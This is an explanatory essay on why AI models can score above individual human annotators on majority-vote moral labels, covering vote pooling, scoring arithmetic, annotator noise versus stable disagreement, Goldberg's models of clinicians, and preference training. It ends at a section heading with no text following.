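# Why AI models can outscore individual annotators on majority-vote moral labels, and what that shows

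## How moral labels are collected and scored

Researchers usually measure how an AI system handles moral questions with a dataset of short texts or situations, each with an answer that counts as correct. Nobody has an answer key for morality, so the researchers ask several people about each item and pool their answers into one. They then check how often a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) gives the pooled answer, and they can score individual people the same way. In a few published comparisons, the model came closer to the pooled answers than the average person did, and in one of them it came closer than every participant.

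In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) explain that a model can outscore a typical individual because the answer key averages many people's judgments, and the model can land nearer to that average. They concede that it "might seem counter-intuitive that a tool outperforms humans" here, since humans define their own values and their judgment ought to be correct by definition. Their explanation is very likely the right place to start. Much of it is arithmetic, which depends on how annotators' votes are combined into an answer key and how the model is scored against it.

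### One item, from question to score

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, collected situations in which someone might have a good excuse for breaking a familiar rule. In one, a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar comes into a deli with a queue. Of the 86 people in the United States who answered, 76 (88.37%) said the customer may skip the queue.

Suppose a dataset builder wants a label for this item and, as is usual, can afford only a handful of answers, not 86. The people who answer are called *annotators*. Many are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and some are students with special training. Five annotators, the item's *panel*, each answer the deli question yes or no on their own. Four choose yes and one chooses no. The *majority label*, the answer most of the panel gave, is therefore yes, and yes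 is then treated as the correct answer. The file that other researchers download may not include the no vote.

The model now gets the same question. It earns a point for yes and nothing for no. Its *accuracy* is the share of items on which its answer matches the label, so 90 matches in 100 items make 90%. For a *human baseline*, the researchers score individual people on the same labels and set the result beside the model's. On the deli item four annotators match the label and one does not, which gives the panel an average of 80%, while a model that answers yes has 100%. Run this over a few hundred items, with a different dissenter each time, and no annotator has a perfect record, even though the annotators between them produced every label. (An annotator's own vote also helps to make the label, which inflates that annotator's score, so some researchers leave the vote out when they score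 the person who cast it.)

The panel's label is only an estimate of the *modal answer*, the most common answer in the population of everyone the builder might have hired. The *modal share* is the fraction of that population that gives the modal answer. Based on the 86 responses, the modal share for the deli item is about 0.88, so a panel of five will nearly always return yes. In a closer case, also used by Jin and colleagues, a summer camp has banned cannonballing into the pool because the noise distracts children in the art tent, and a child needs to jump in quickly because a bee is attacking her. About 70% of respondents thought that was OK. If 0.70 is the true modal share, about one in six five-person panels would return the opposite label just because of who happened to be on them.

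Pooling reduces the responses to each case to a single 0 or 1, whatever the split. The deli customer, approved by 88% of respondents, and the child with the bee, approved by 70%, both become "permissible". 31.67% would let a small, quiet child cannonball although her splash could ruin the art that the rule protects, and 3.33% think it acceptable for a man to break all his neighbour's windows for a hundred dollars. Both cases become "not permissible". A model that disagrees with the majority about the splash loses as much as a model that approves of breaking the windows, although nearly a third of the human respondents also disagreed with the majority about the splash.

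Dataset builders can avoid some of this by discarding contested items. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, did so for ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. Its everyday scenarios are labelled by whether the narrator did something they clearly should not have done. Crowdworkers wrote the short scenarios, five other workers relabelled each one, and the team kept it only if at least four of the five gave the same answer. The longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong, and the team kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The team also told its writers to avoid divisive topics such as capital punishment. These rules largely remove the questions on which an individual would most often disagree with the majority. That should raise both the human baseline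 and the model's score, but it also means that both mostly measure performance on questions with broad agreement.

### Verdicts, detection and predicting the consensus

A model's "moral accuracy" can be measured on quite different tasks. In a *verdict task*, the annotator judges whether an act is right, wrong or acceptable. The deli question and the everyday scenarios in ETHICS are both examples. In ETHICS, taking a penny off the street is usually fine, but taking the cash from a wallet found there is not.

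In a *detection task*, the annotator reads a text and judges whether its author is expressing a moral concern, whatever the annotator thinks of that concern. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), at least three trained annotators did this for each of 16,123 Reddit comments. The categories come from moral foundations theory in psychology, which sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, loyalty, authority and purity. The corpus's coding guide gives the example of a sports fan who vows to stick with a team whether it wins 10–0 or loses 0–10. The correct label is Loyalty, though the word never appears, and it applies even if the annotator finds such devotion silly. The puzzle that Bulla and colleagues raise comes from a detection task on the same comments, and they expressly distinguish their work from studies of how models judge acts. A high score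 on this task is evidence that a model can recognise moral language, but it doesn't show whether the model would give good moral advice.

In detection, the "correct" answer can also depend on the pooling rule. Trager and colleagues count a concern as present when at least half of a comment's annotators marked it, so two out of four are enough. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, took labels from the same corpus but counted a concern as present if even one annotator had marked it. If one of three annotators read a comment as an expression of loyalty, the comment is negative under the first rule and positive under the second, so the same model prediction would be scored as correct under one rule and wrong under the other.

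Plain accuracy is a poor measure for this task because most comments express none of the concerns. By majority vote, only 323 of the 16,123 comments express Purity, so a model that never answered "Purity" would be right 98% of the time. Researchers therefore tend to report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R). Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that match the labels, and recall is the share of labelled positives that the model finds. F1 is calculated as 2PR/(P + R) and is low if either fraction is low. The model that never answers "Purity" has a recall of zero, so its F1 is also zero.

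In a *consensus-prediction task*, the goal is to estimate how a group of people would answer. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as reading in church or laughing at a job interview. A sample of 555 Americans rated how appropriate these were on a scale from 0 to 9. Each person rated 50 scenarios, which gave about 40 ratings per scenario. The models were instead instructed to estimate the average rating that US respondents would give. For reading in church, the human average was 6.43 and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, estimated 2.73, an error of 3.70. The models are scored by mean absolute error, which is the average size of these errors across all scenarios, regardless of direction. Lower scores are better.

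The human participants gave their own ratings, but the researchers scored them as if they had been guessing the group's average. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm, so they are in effect estimating the consensus too. They also list the mismatch as a limitation and suggest giving people and models the same task. The defence seems reasonable for manners in church. It is weaker where people knowingly give an unusual view, because they might have predicted the average well if asked.

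In practice, verdict tasks and consensus prediction overlap. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the justice and duties parts of ETHICS, they asked it whether "most people" would believe a statement reasonable. For another part, they had workers rank how pleasant situations would be to a typical person from the US. Jin and colleagues asked participants whether an act was OK, but defined the model's task as predicting whether humans tend to keep the rule or break it. A dataset's name is therefore not much of a guide to what its scores measure, and one has to check the instructions given to both the people and the model.

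### Average annotator, best annotator, better judge

"Above human" can mean claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the model beats the average annotator. To support it, researchers need to score each annotator on the same labels they use for the model, then average those scores. A model can beat that average just by reliably giving the common answer.

To claim that a model beats the best annotator, rather than the average one, researchers also need records of who gave which answer, and enough items from each person that the top score is not just luck. A dataset with only majority labels supports neither claim. Bulla and colleagues had the individual records and made both comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored somewhat above the average annotator and slightly below the best ones.

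A "human" score also depends on whose answers are measured. Hendrycks and colleagues had English-speaking annotators in India relabel the short everyday scenarios in their test set and reported 93.9% accuracy. That figure compares the majority vote of ten people per item with the existing label, which is also a pooled answer, so it does not show how any individual annotator scored.

Even perfect agreement with majority labels cannot show that a model judges better than people do, because a model that matched every label would also repeat every mistake the majority made. Showing better judgment requires a standard independent of the vote, some reason to think an answer correct other than that most people gave it. How hard such a standard is to find depends on the task. In detection, one could in principle ask the commenter what they meant. In consensus prediction, the group's average is the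 fact to be estimated, so a model that comes closer to it than everyone else is better at estimating it. For verdicts, there is no commenter to ask and the average is not obviously the target, so the claim of better judgment is most interesting there but has the least direct support from the labels.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators disagree for different reasons, which a vote count does not separate. One is carelessness, as when people hurry, misread a question or skip the hard part. Bulla and colleagues describe an annotator who left most of the comments with moral content unmarked, but the labels alone cannot show whether this annotator was inattentive or had a strict idea of what counts as moral. Ambiguous wording also causes disagreement. The coding guide of Trager and colleagues discusses a remark that everything going on with abortion these days is "reprehensible". It might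 express Equality if a supporter of civil rights wrote it, or Purity if a conservative Christian did, and the annotator does not know who wrote it. "Reading in church" is also ambiguous, since it could mean reading a hymn book or a thriller. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that idioms and misunderstandings, more than culture, explain many of the mismatches with their Indian annotators. But people also hold different moral views. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), 612 annotators reviewed values, rights and duties listed for 100 situations and agreed with them 81% of the time on average. The paper suggests that some who disagreed may have found a value reasonable for somebody to hold without sharing it. Trager and colleagues trained their annotators for two months but still encouraged them not to set aside their own beliefs for the sake of agreement, because pressure to agree can hide real variation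 in moral views.

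## Why a single annotator often disagrees with the majority

Carelessness, ambiguous wording and real moral disagreement all lower annotators' scores in the same way. If 75% of people would answer yes to an item, an annotator picked at random has a 75% chance of matching the majority answer, whether the other 25% misread the question or thought hard about it and disagreed. The average human score therefore depends only on how divided people are, whatever the reason.

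### The average annotator and the model

If a share mᵢ of annotators gave the most common answer to yes/no item i, a randomly chosen annotator matches that answer with probability mᵢ. The average annotator's expected score on a set of such items is therefore the mean of the mᵢ. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) likewise defines the average annotator as one picked at random, and notes that this person's accuracy is the mean of the individual accuracies. If everyone answers every item, averaging over people and averaging over items give the same number.

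To keep the arithmetic clean, suppose the answer key contains the true modal answers, as if the dataset builder had asked the whole population instead of a small panel. Let aᵢ be the probability that the model picks the modal answer to item i. Its expected score is the mean of the aᵢ, and it beats the average annotator whenever

mean of aᵢ > mean of mᵢ.

To outscore an individual annotator, a model only has to match the majority label more often than the annotator does. Moral insight might help it do this, but so would any other information about which answer is more common.

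If a model imitated people perfectly, saying yes to each item exactly as often as they do, aᵢ would equal mᵢ on every item and the model would tie with the average annotator. A model outscores the average annotator by varying less than people do. On an item where 75% of people say yes, a model that has learned in training to say yes every time scores 100%, while people average 75%.

No model can score above 100%, so its lead over the average annotator can't exceed the average share of annotators who disagree with the majority. On some tasks that share is small. PAWS, for example, is a dataset of sentence pairs that annotators judged to be paraphrases or not, and *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) cites 94.7% agreement between a single annotator and the majority vote on part of it. A model that matched every majority label there would lead by only 5.3 points. Moral questions can allow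 a much larger lead, unless the dataset builder has removed the contested ones.

### A worked example with 100 items

Suppose that, in a set of 100 items, 95% of annotators agree on each of 50 items, 75% agree on each of another 30, and 55% agree on each of the last 20. The model gives the majority answer on 98% of the items in the first group, 90% in the second, and 60% in the third.

| Items | Modal share | Average annotator's matches | Model's matches | Model's lead |
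|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 49 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 22.5 | 27 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| **100** | | **81** | **88** | **7** |

The model scores 88% and the average annotator 81%. Most of the lead comes from the middle group, where a clear majority agrees but a quarter of people dissent. On the nearly even items, the model is not much better than chance, but it is still slightly ahead because the average annotator scores only 55%. A model can therefore lead comfortably overall while being close to useless at predicting which way people lean on the questions that divide them most.

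The lead also shrinks if one compares the model with individual people instead of with the modal answer. The model agrees with a random person when both give the modal answer or when both give the other one, which happens with probability

aᵢmᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − mᵢ).

Averaged over the 100 items, the model matches the majority label 88% of the time but agrees with a random person only about 78% of the time. If mᵢ is the share of people who chose the majority label on item i, two random people agree on that item with probability mᵢ² + (1 − mᵢ)², and the average is about 74%. The model's seven-point lead over individuals in matching the majority therefore becomes a lead of less than four points in agreeing with a random person. The lead shrinks because the model's advantage in agreement on each item is (aᵢ − mᵢ)(2mᵢ − 1), where aᵢ is its probability of choosing the majority label, and the second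 factor is close to zero when opinion is nearly even. Even a model that always matched the majority would agree with a random person only 81% of the time.

This affects how to read studies that report agreement between individuals. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three doctoral students classify political texts from 14 published studies, using the same written instructions. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. These were not moral labels, but a result like this, which suggests parity, can be consistent with an "above human" score on majority labels. The four-point difference in the worked example is about the size of the sampling error on 100 texts, the number the team drew from each study, so it would be easy to miss in any one study.

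### Beating every annotator

The claim that a model is better than *any* annotator is much stronger, and here the reasons for disagreement start to matter.

Suppose that all the disagreement is idiosyncratic noise, meaning chance variation that differs from person to person or moment to moment and cancels out when answers are pooled. Every annotator has the same probability mᵢ of giving the modal answer to item i, so their scores differ only by luck. The variance of an annotator's number of matches is the sum of mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) over the items. In the example this is 12.95, so scores on the 100 items have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points.

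The model's 88% is a little under two standard deviations above the average of 81%. Roughly 1.5% of annotators would beat it by luck. In a group of ten, probably none would. In a group of about 45, there is a 50% chance that at least one would. In a group of 500, about eight would be expected to, and the luckiest would score around 91%. The model and the population are the same in each case, so whether the model "beat every annotator" depends partly on how many annotators there were.

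A longer test also makes it less likely that any annotator beats the model. On 1,000 items with the same mix, the standard deviation of annotators' scores falls to about 1.1 points, which puts the model's 88% about six standard deviations above their average. The chance that even one of 500 annotators beats the model is well under one in a million. If disagreement were pure noise, any model with a higher expected score than the annotators would beat all of them on a long enough test.

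Suppose instead that the disagreement is stable, so that people would give the same answers if asked again. Sixty percent of annotators have mainstream views and match the modal answer 90% of the time, while the other 40% match it 67.5% of the time. The average is still 81% (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 67.5). These figures fit the modal shares in the table if, for instance, the mainstream annotators match all 50 of the easiest items, 27 of the 30 in the middle group and 13 of the 20 closest ones. All the mainstream annotators beat the model, which makes 300 out of 500, compared with eight when the disagreement was pure noise. The model therefore scores higher than the annotators' average but lower than most of them. A longer test would not change this, because the mainstream annotators' advantage is not due to chance.

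The smallest modal share in the example is 0.55, so if disagreement is stable enough, the same 55% of people could be in the majority on every item. They would all score 100%, and a model could at best tie with them.

Models sometimes outscore the best annotator and sometimes don't. *Learn2Agree* (2021), a paper on medical data, scored each annotator by agreement with the others. On recordings of people with chronic pain, its model scored higher than the annotator who agreed most with the rest. On X-ray images, its best model scored below one of the annotators. The paper used the same method both times, so the outcome seems to depend a good deal on the annotators and the task.

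### Telling noise from stable disagreement

Both versions of the worked example produce the same vote counts and majority labels, so we can't use those to tell the versions apart. A record of who gave which answer helps, because we can use it to see how widely annotators' scores vary. On the 100 items, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points if disagreement were pure noise, and about 11 points with the two stable groups. A wide spread is therefore evidence of lasting differences between annotators, though not necessarily moral ones, since some people may just be consistently less careful.

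Asking the same person the same question again is a more direct test. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out formally what it can reveal about choices between two options, assuming that each person has a fixed probability of choosing either one. If the votes on an item split 50–50, everyone may be choosing effectively at random, half may firmly favour one option and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and the form made them choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that single, anonymous votes cannot distinguish these cases, however many one collects.

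Asking people the same question twice can separate firm disagreement from disagreement caused by their own inconsistency. Let D_diff be the probability that two different people give different answers, and D_same the probability that one person gives different answers on two occasions. If everyone tosses a coin, both are 50% and the gap is zero. If half the people are firmly on each side, D_diff is still 50% but D_same is zero. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap, D_diff − D_same, exactly measures the persistent part of the disagreement, since it equals half the variance between people in their average answers when the two options are coded as +1 and −1. The proof requires a person's repeated answers to be independent given their fixed tendency. If people remember their previous answer and repeat it, they will look more settled than they are.

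In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, six scenarios came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their characteristics to make the repeats harder to recognise.

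On the most contested scenario, 52.9% of responses favoured one of the two patients, but on average people gave their own usual answer 86.4% of the time. One can estimate from that average and the reported spread around it that a person shown the scenario twice would give different answers about 20% of the time. Two different people would disagree about 50% of the time. So somewhat more than half of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people, and the same calculation gives a similar result for the other two contested scenarios. On the three scenarios meant to be easy, more than 99% of responses favoured the same patient and people hardly ever changed their answers.

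Real annotators are thus somewhere between the two versions of the example. Their labels are noisy enough for luck to matter on a short test, but they also disagree consistently enough that one shouldn't expect every annotator to score below the model on a long test. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also suggests that there is stable disagreement in subjective language tasks, such as labelling emotions. It reports better performance from grouping annotators who tend to agree with one another, which would be surprising if annotators differed only by chance.

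The kidney studies also suggest that haste doesn't fully explain the noise. On that most contested scenario, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients about equally. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of the same type, *Moral Change or Noise?*, and analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. These participants changed their answers to a repeated scenario around 6–20% of the time on average, and more often on difficult scenarios. Some were much steadier than others, and steady annotators with mainstream views are the hardest for a model to outscore.

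People sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied more on the characteristics they considered most important as the sessions went on. Fatigue could explain this, or the participants may have worked out what they thought. The gap between D_diff and D_same counts any change of answer as impersistent, including one that the person could defend.

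Chance errors also occur when the question has nothing to do with values. Xu and colleagues showed ten crowdworkers 100 images, each containing 20 to 40 coloured shapes, and asked which colour was most common. Each image had one right answer, and the average worker gave it 83.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 54.2% when the question was about the most common shape instead. An average human score of 81% on a moral dataset therefore does not by itself indicate deep moral disagreement.

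### Ratings instead of yes or no

When people answer on a scale, the usual target is the group's mean rating. An annotator who reports their own view has an error equal to the distance between that view and the mean. Averaged over all annotators, this error measures how spread out opinions are, and it is about 0.8 standard deviations if ratings follow a bell curve. A model that estimates the mean could have zero error however divided people are.

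A model can outscore every annotator more easily when the label is a mean rating than when it is a yes/no answer. If half the people rate an act 1 and the other half rate it 8, the mean is 4.5 and everyone misses it by 3.5 points. A model that answers 4.5 matches the label exactly, although nobody holds that opinion. On a yes/no item, most people match the modal answer by definition, so if people split along the same lines from item to item, some annotators will score very high. On a rating scale, even people with mainstream views will usually be some distance from the mean.

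The norms study by Strimling and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the effect. For a typical scenario, the standard error of the mean was 0.32 with about 40 ratings, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points (0.32 × √40) on the 0-to-9 scale. If their distribution was roughly bell-shaped, the average person would miss the mean by about 1.6 points. GPT-4.5 missed it by 0.68, though it could answer to two decimal places while the participants had to choose whole numbers. When the researchers rounded its estimates, its error rose to 0.75 and two of the 555 participants did better.

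Luck helps people much less here than in the 100-item example. If everyone's misses were independent draws from the same bell curve, a participant's average miss over 50 scenarios would have a standard deviation of only about 0.17 points around a mean of 1.6, so 0.68 is more than five standard deviations below the mean. To get that close, a person would need to hold nearly average opinions on scenario after scenario. The two participants who beat the rounded estimates may have done that, or they may have been given unusually many scenarios on which people agree.

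Some of a person's distance from the mean is temporary. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, on a seven-point scale, and then rate them again about a week later. 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% of all ratings moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, which suggests that about two-thirds of the variance between people was stable over the week.

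People's judgments of everyday norms may well be steadier than their judgments of sacrificial dilemmas, but suppose the same fraction applied to both. Asking each participant about the same scenarios many times and averaging the answers would then remove the momentary part. Their typical error would fall from about 1.6 points to about 1.3, still nearly twice GPT-4.5's. The remaining 1.3 points would come from people's settled opinions, which participants had been asked to give.

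## How a model learns the majority answer

To beat the average annotator, a model has to give the most common answer more reliably than people do. This is roughly what happens when a model learns from people's answers, including their slips and disagreements, and then has to give its single most likely answer. Psychologists noticed something similar more than fifty years ago.

### From split votes to one answer

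A *classifier* is a model that sorts items into fixed categories. Most classifiers give each category a probability, and developers usually train them to reduce *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label in the data. If the label is yes, the loss is 0.11 for a model that gave yes a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for one that gave it 0.1.

Take an item on which 70% of votes are yes, and let p be the model's probability for yes. Its average loss over many votes is

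L(p) = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve, −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. A model that predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A model that predicts 0.99 has a loss of 1.39, because each no vote then adds a very large loss. With any number of categories, the prediction with the lowest expected log loss is the distribution of the votes. Ideally, then, the model learns how people split, but the loss doesn't indicate which side is right.

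Scoring usually requires a yes or a no, however. If the program draws its answer at random from the 70/30 distribution, it will only match the average annotator's score. If it picks the most likely answer, it will output yes every time. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, since 0.55 and 0.95 both lead to yes, except on close items, where a small error can put it on the wrong side of 0.5.

Adjusting a language model's *temperature*, T, moves it between these two extremes. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves a 70/30 split as it is, 0.5 turns it into about 84/16, and at 0.1 the answer is yes more than 99.9% of the time.

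### How similar items pool their votes

A training set may contain only one vote per item, so it doesn't show how annotators split on any single item. A model can still learn the split from similar items. For example, a training set might include 25 scenarios in which someone with an urgent medical need jumps a queue, with one vote on each. If 70% of annotators would answer yes to each scenario, any one label has a 30% chance of being the minority answer. But about 17 or 18 of the 25 votes will be yes, so a model that treats the scenarios as alike will estimate the probability of yes at near 0.7 and answer yes to all 25. The majority of 25 such votes is yes about 98% of the time, compared with 84% for five votes.

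Many datasets provide the panel's majority label instead of individual votes. Using the majority label removes some of the noise before training starts and does not change which answer is most likely.

Pooling can fail in two ways. A large network may memorise every training label, including the noisy ones, which lowers its loss on those items but teaches it little about new ones. Or it may pool items that people judge differently. If one of the queue-jumpers is only pretending to be ill, a model that misses this will give the usual answer, even though most people would give the opposite one.

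Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) work out in *Transcendence* when a model trained only to imitate a group of experts can outperform all of them. They assume that a randomly chosen expert labels each example. A model that reproduces the resulting mixture of answers gets exactly the experts' average score, so it cannot beat the best of them. At a low temperature, the model effectively takes a majority vote, and it can beat the best expert if the experts' mistakes differ enough. In one test, five artificial experts each labeled part of a set of 10,000 examples using a randomly distorted version of the correct rule. A simple model trained on these labels outperformed the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

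In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on human games from the website Lichess, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. This advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' moves were too similar, and moves in that dataset did vary less in the positions they could compare. They describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and do not claim that it produces new reasoning.

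### Goldberg's models of clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula fitted to a clinician's own judgments could outperform the clinician. He used data the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis and a profile of scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

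Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings. The model was a weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores, with the weights that best reproduced those ratings. He did not use the actual diagnoses in the fitting, yet 25 of the 29 models (86%) predicted them better than the psychologist they imitated. Most of the gains were small, as these correlations with the diagnosis show.

| | Psychologists' ratings | Linear models |
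|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they still won 72% of the comparisons, so their advantage didn't come only from being tested on the same profiles they were fitted to.

Goldberg used an equation to separate what a model gains from what it loses. A psychologist's correlation with the diagnosis is

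G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and G measures how closely the model of the psychologist agrees with that best sum. Rₛ measures how well the model reproduces the psychologist's own ratings. The second term measures the psychologist's useful knowledge that a weighted sum can't capture, such as an informative combination of scores. The model's correlation with the diagnosis is G·Rₑ, which is what the psychologist would have achieved by applying the same weights perfectly every time. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46 and Rₛ 0.77. Departures from the weighted sum lowered the psychologist's correlation by about 0.07, and the knowledge outside the sum raised it by a little under 0.05, so the model's correlation was higher by about 0.03.

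Modelling the average of all 29 ratings did not improve it. Averaging had already removed most of the individual noise, so a model could remove little more, and it still lost the knowledge that a weighted sum misses. The average also did better than the typical model of a single rater, so pooling many people's ratings helped more than smoothing out one person's. A classifier trained on the votes of many annotators can both pool their judgments and smooth out noise.

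Later reviews found the same pattern. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analysed 259 judgment tasks and found that judges' answers correlated with the correct answer at 0.55 on average, while the answers of models built from those judges correlated at 0.64. They did not test the models on new cases, so 0.64 may be somewhat too high. The models' advantage was larger when judges were inconsistent or inexperienced. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which judges received feedback. The models did better than the judges in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. Their average lead was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, although Kaufmann and Wittmann do not consider the effect of expertise clearly established.

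### Why the models of judges win

Goldberg's explanation is that a judge has a reasonable policy but applies it unevenly when bored, tired or distracted, and the model extracts the policy without the lapses. However, Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear models with random weights also outperform real judges, even though random weights aren't derived from any judge's policy.

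A later paper by Dawes, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives an example from graduate admissions. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings. The correlation for the admissions committee's ratings was 0.19, though Dawes could calculate this for only 23 of the 111 students. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found that random weights, applied consistently, reliably outperformed experts in three sets of hiring decisions covering 847 cases.

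On this view, people know which factors matter and in which direction, and almost any formula that uses this knowledge consistently will beat them. The evidence seems to favour consistency as the main cause, but the choice of inputs also matters. In one disputed study, 43 bank loan officers tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and 77% of the officers did better than their models. Dawes recounts that Goldberg rescaled the very uneven financial ratios, refitted the models, and found that 72% of them now beat the officers.

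To predict majority labels, a moral classifier has to learn which considerations affect people's judgments and in which direction. Consistency alone is not enough, because a classifier that labels every case "yes" is perfectly consistent but predicts majority labels badly. Once a classifier has learned the relevant considerations, it applies them more consistently than a tired annotator does.

Goldberg's study is only partly comparable to moral datasets, because he had an outside criterion. He could show that the models came closer to the patients' actual diagnoses. Without such a criterion, as in a moral dataset, he could have shown only that they came closer to the psychologists' consensus. The diagnoses were also human judgments, but they did not come from the 29 psychologists' ratings. Xu and colleagues, who cite Goldberg as a precedent, distinguish accuracy against the true label from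 agreement with pooled human labels, and complain that many benchmarks fail to separate the two.

### Models that nobody fitted to the dataset

Many recent comparisons use a chat model that was not trained on the dataset. The researchers put each item into a prompt and record the reply. The argument about log loss still partly applies, because developers first use the same loss to train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. If writers disagree about whether reading at the dinner table is rude, the model's probabilities should reflect how often each view appears in the text.

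But how often a view appears in text can differ from how many people hold it. People who write about manners are not a random sample of the population, and they probably write more about behaviour that annoys them than about behaviour nobody minds. This might help explain why GPT-4.5 underestimated how acceptable people find reading in church, but that is a guess.

Strimling and colleagues take their results as evidence that statistical learning from language alone can produce a sophisticated model of social norms. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because developers also train commercial chat models on which replies people prefer.

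Lowering the temperature concentrates a prompted model's answers on the likeliest one, as it does for a classifier. Zhang and colleagues tested several language models with up to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages and found that answers improved at lower temperatures. When the answer is a rating, averaging repeated replies removes some of the model's random variation. Strimling and colleagues averaged five replies per scenario. Neither method helps if the model's likeliest answer or typical rating is wrong.

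The prompt in the norms study asked for the average US rating. It also cleared up possible misreadings, for example by explaining that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. A prompt like this explicitly asks for the common answer, not the model's own opinion, which might be unusual.

*Preference training.* This might narrow a model's answers towards the common one. People compare pairs of replies, the developer trains a second model to predict which reply they will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce replies with high predicted scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical treatment, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

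old probability × exp(r/β),

where r is the predicted score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts at 70/30, and 70% of raters prefer the reply that says yes. If the scores reflect exactly that preference, exp(r) favours yes by 7 to 3. With β = 1, the model's probabilities become about 84/16, and with β = 0.25 they become about 99/1. In this simple case, preference training has the same effect as a lower temperature, but the change is now part of the model and remains when the temperature is 1.

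Real raters may reward a balanced reply over a firm yes, or follow the developer's guidelines instead of their own moral views. They may also disagree with the dataset's annotators, in which case the training could move the model away from the majority label. Zhang and colleagues leave preference training out of their analysis, so it is conjecture that it contributed to any above-human score on moral labels. Narrowing the model's answers from 70/30 to 99/1 would also make no difference where researchers already take the likeliest answer, which is yes in both cases. One could test the idea by giving a model the same items before and after its preference training, at a temperature of 1, and checking how far its answers narrow and in which direction.

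*Labels in the training data.* ETHICS has been public since 2020, so later models' training data may include its test labels. The data may also include the Reddit threads behind its longer scenarios, along with their verdicts. A model that memorized the labels could match the majority without learning anything general about what people think.

Items that closely divide the public can help show whether a model has had access to the labels. If 55% of the population would say yes, the majority of a five-person panel will say yes only about 59% of the time, so even a model that always gave the population's majority answer would match only that share of the labels. A model that matched 90% of them on a few hundred such items would almost certainly have had some access to the labels.

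The ratings in the norms study could also have leaked into the models' training data, since participants gave them in January 2023, more than two years before the researchers queried the models. But a model that had memorised the average ratings is unlikely to have been so far off on the one for reading in church.

### The errors that pooling keeps

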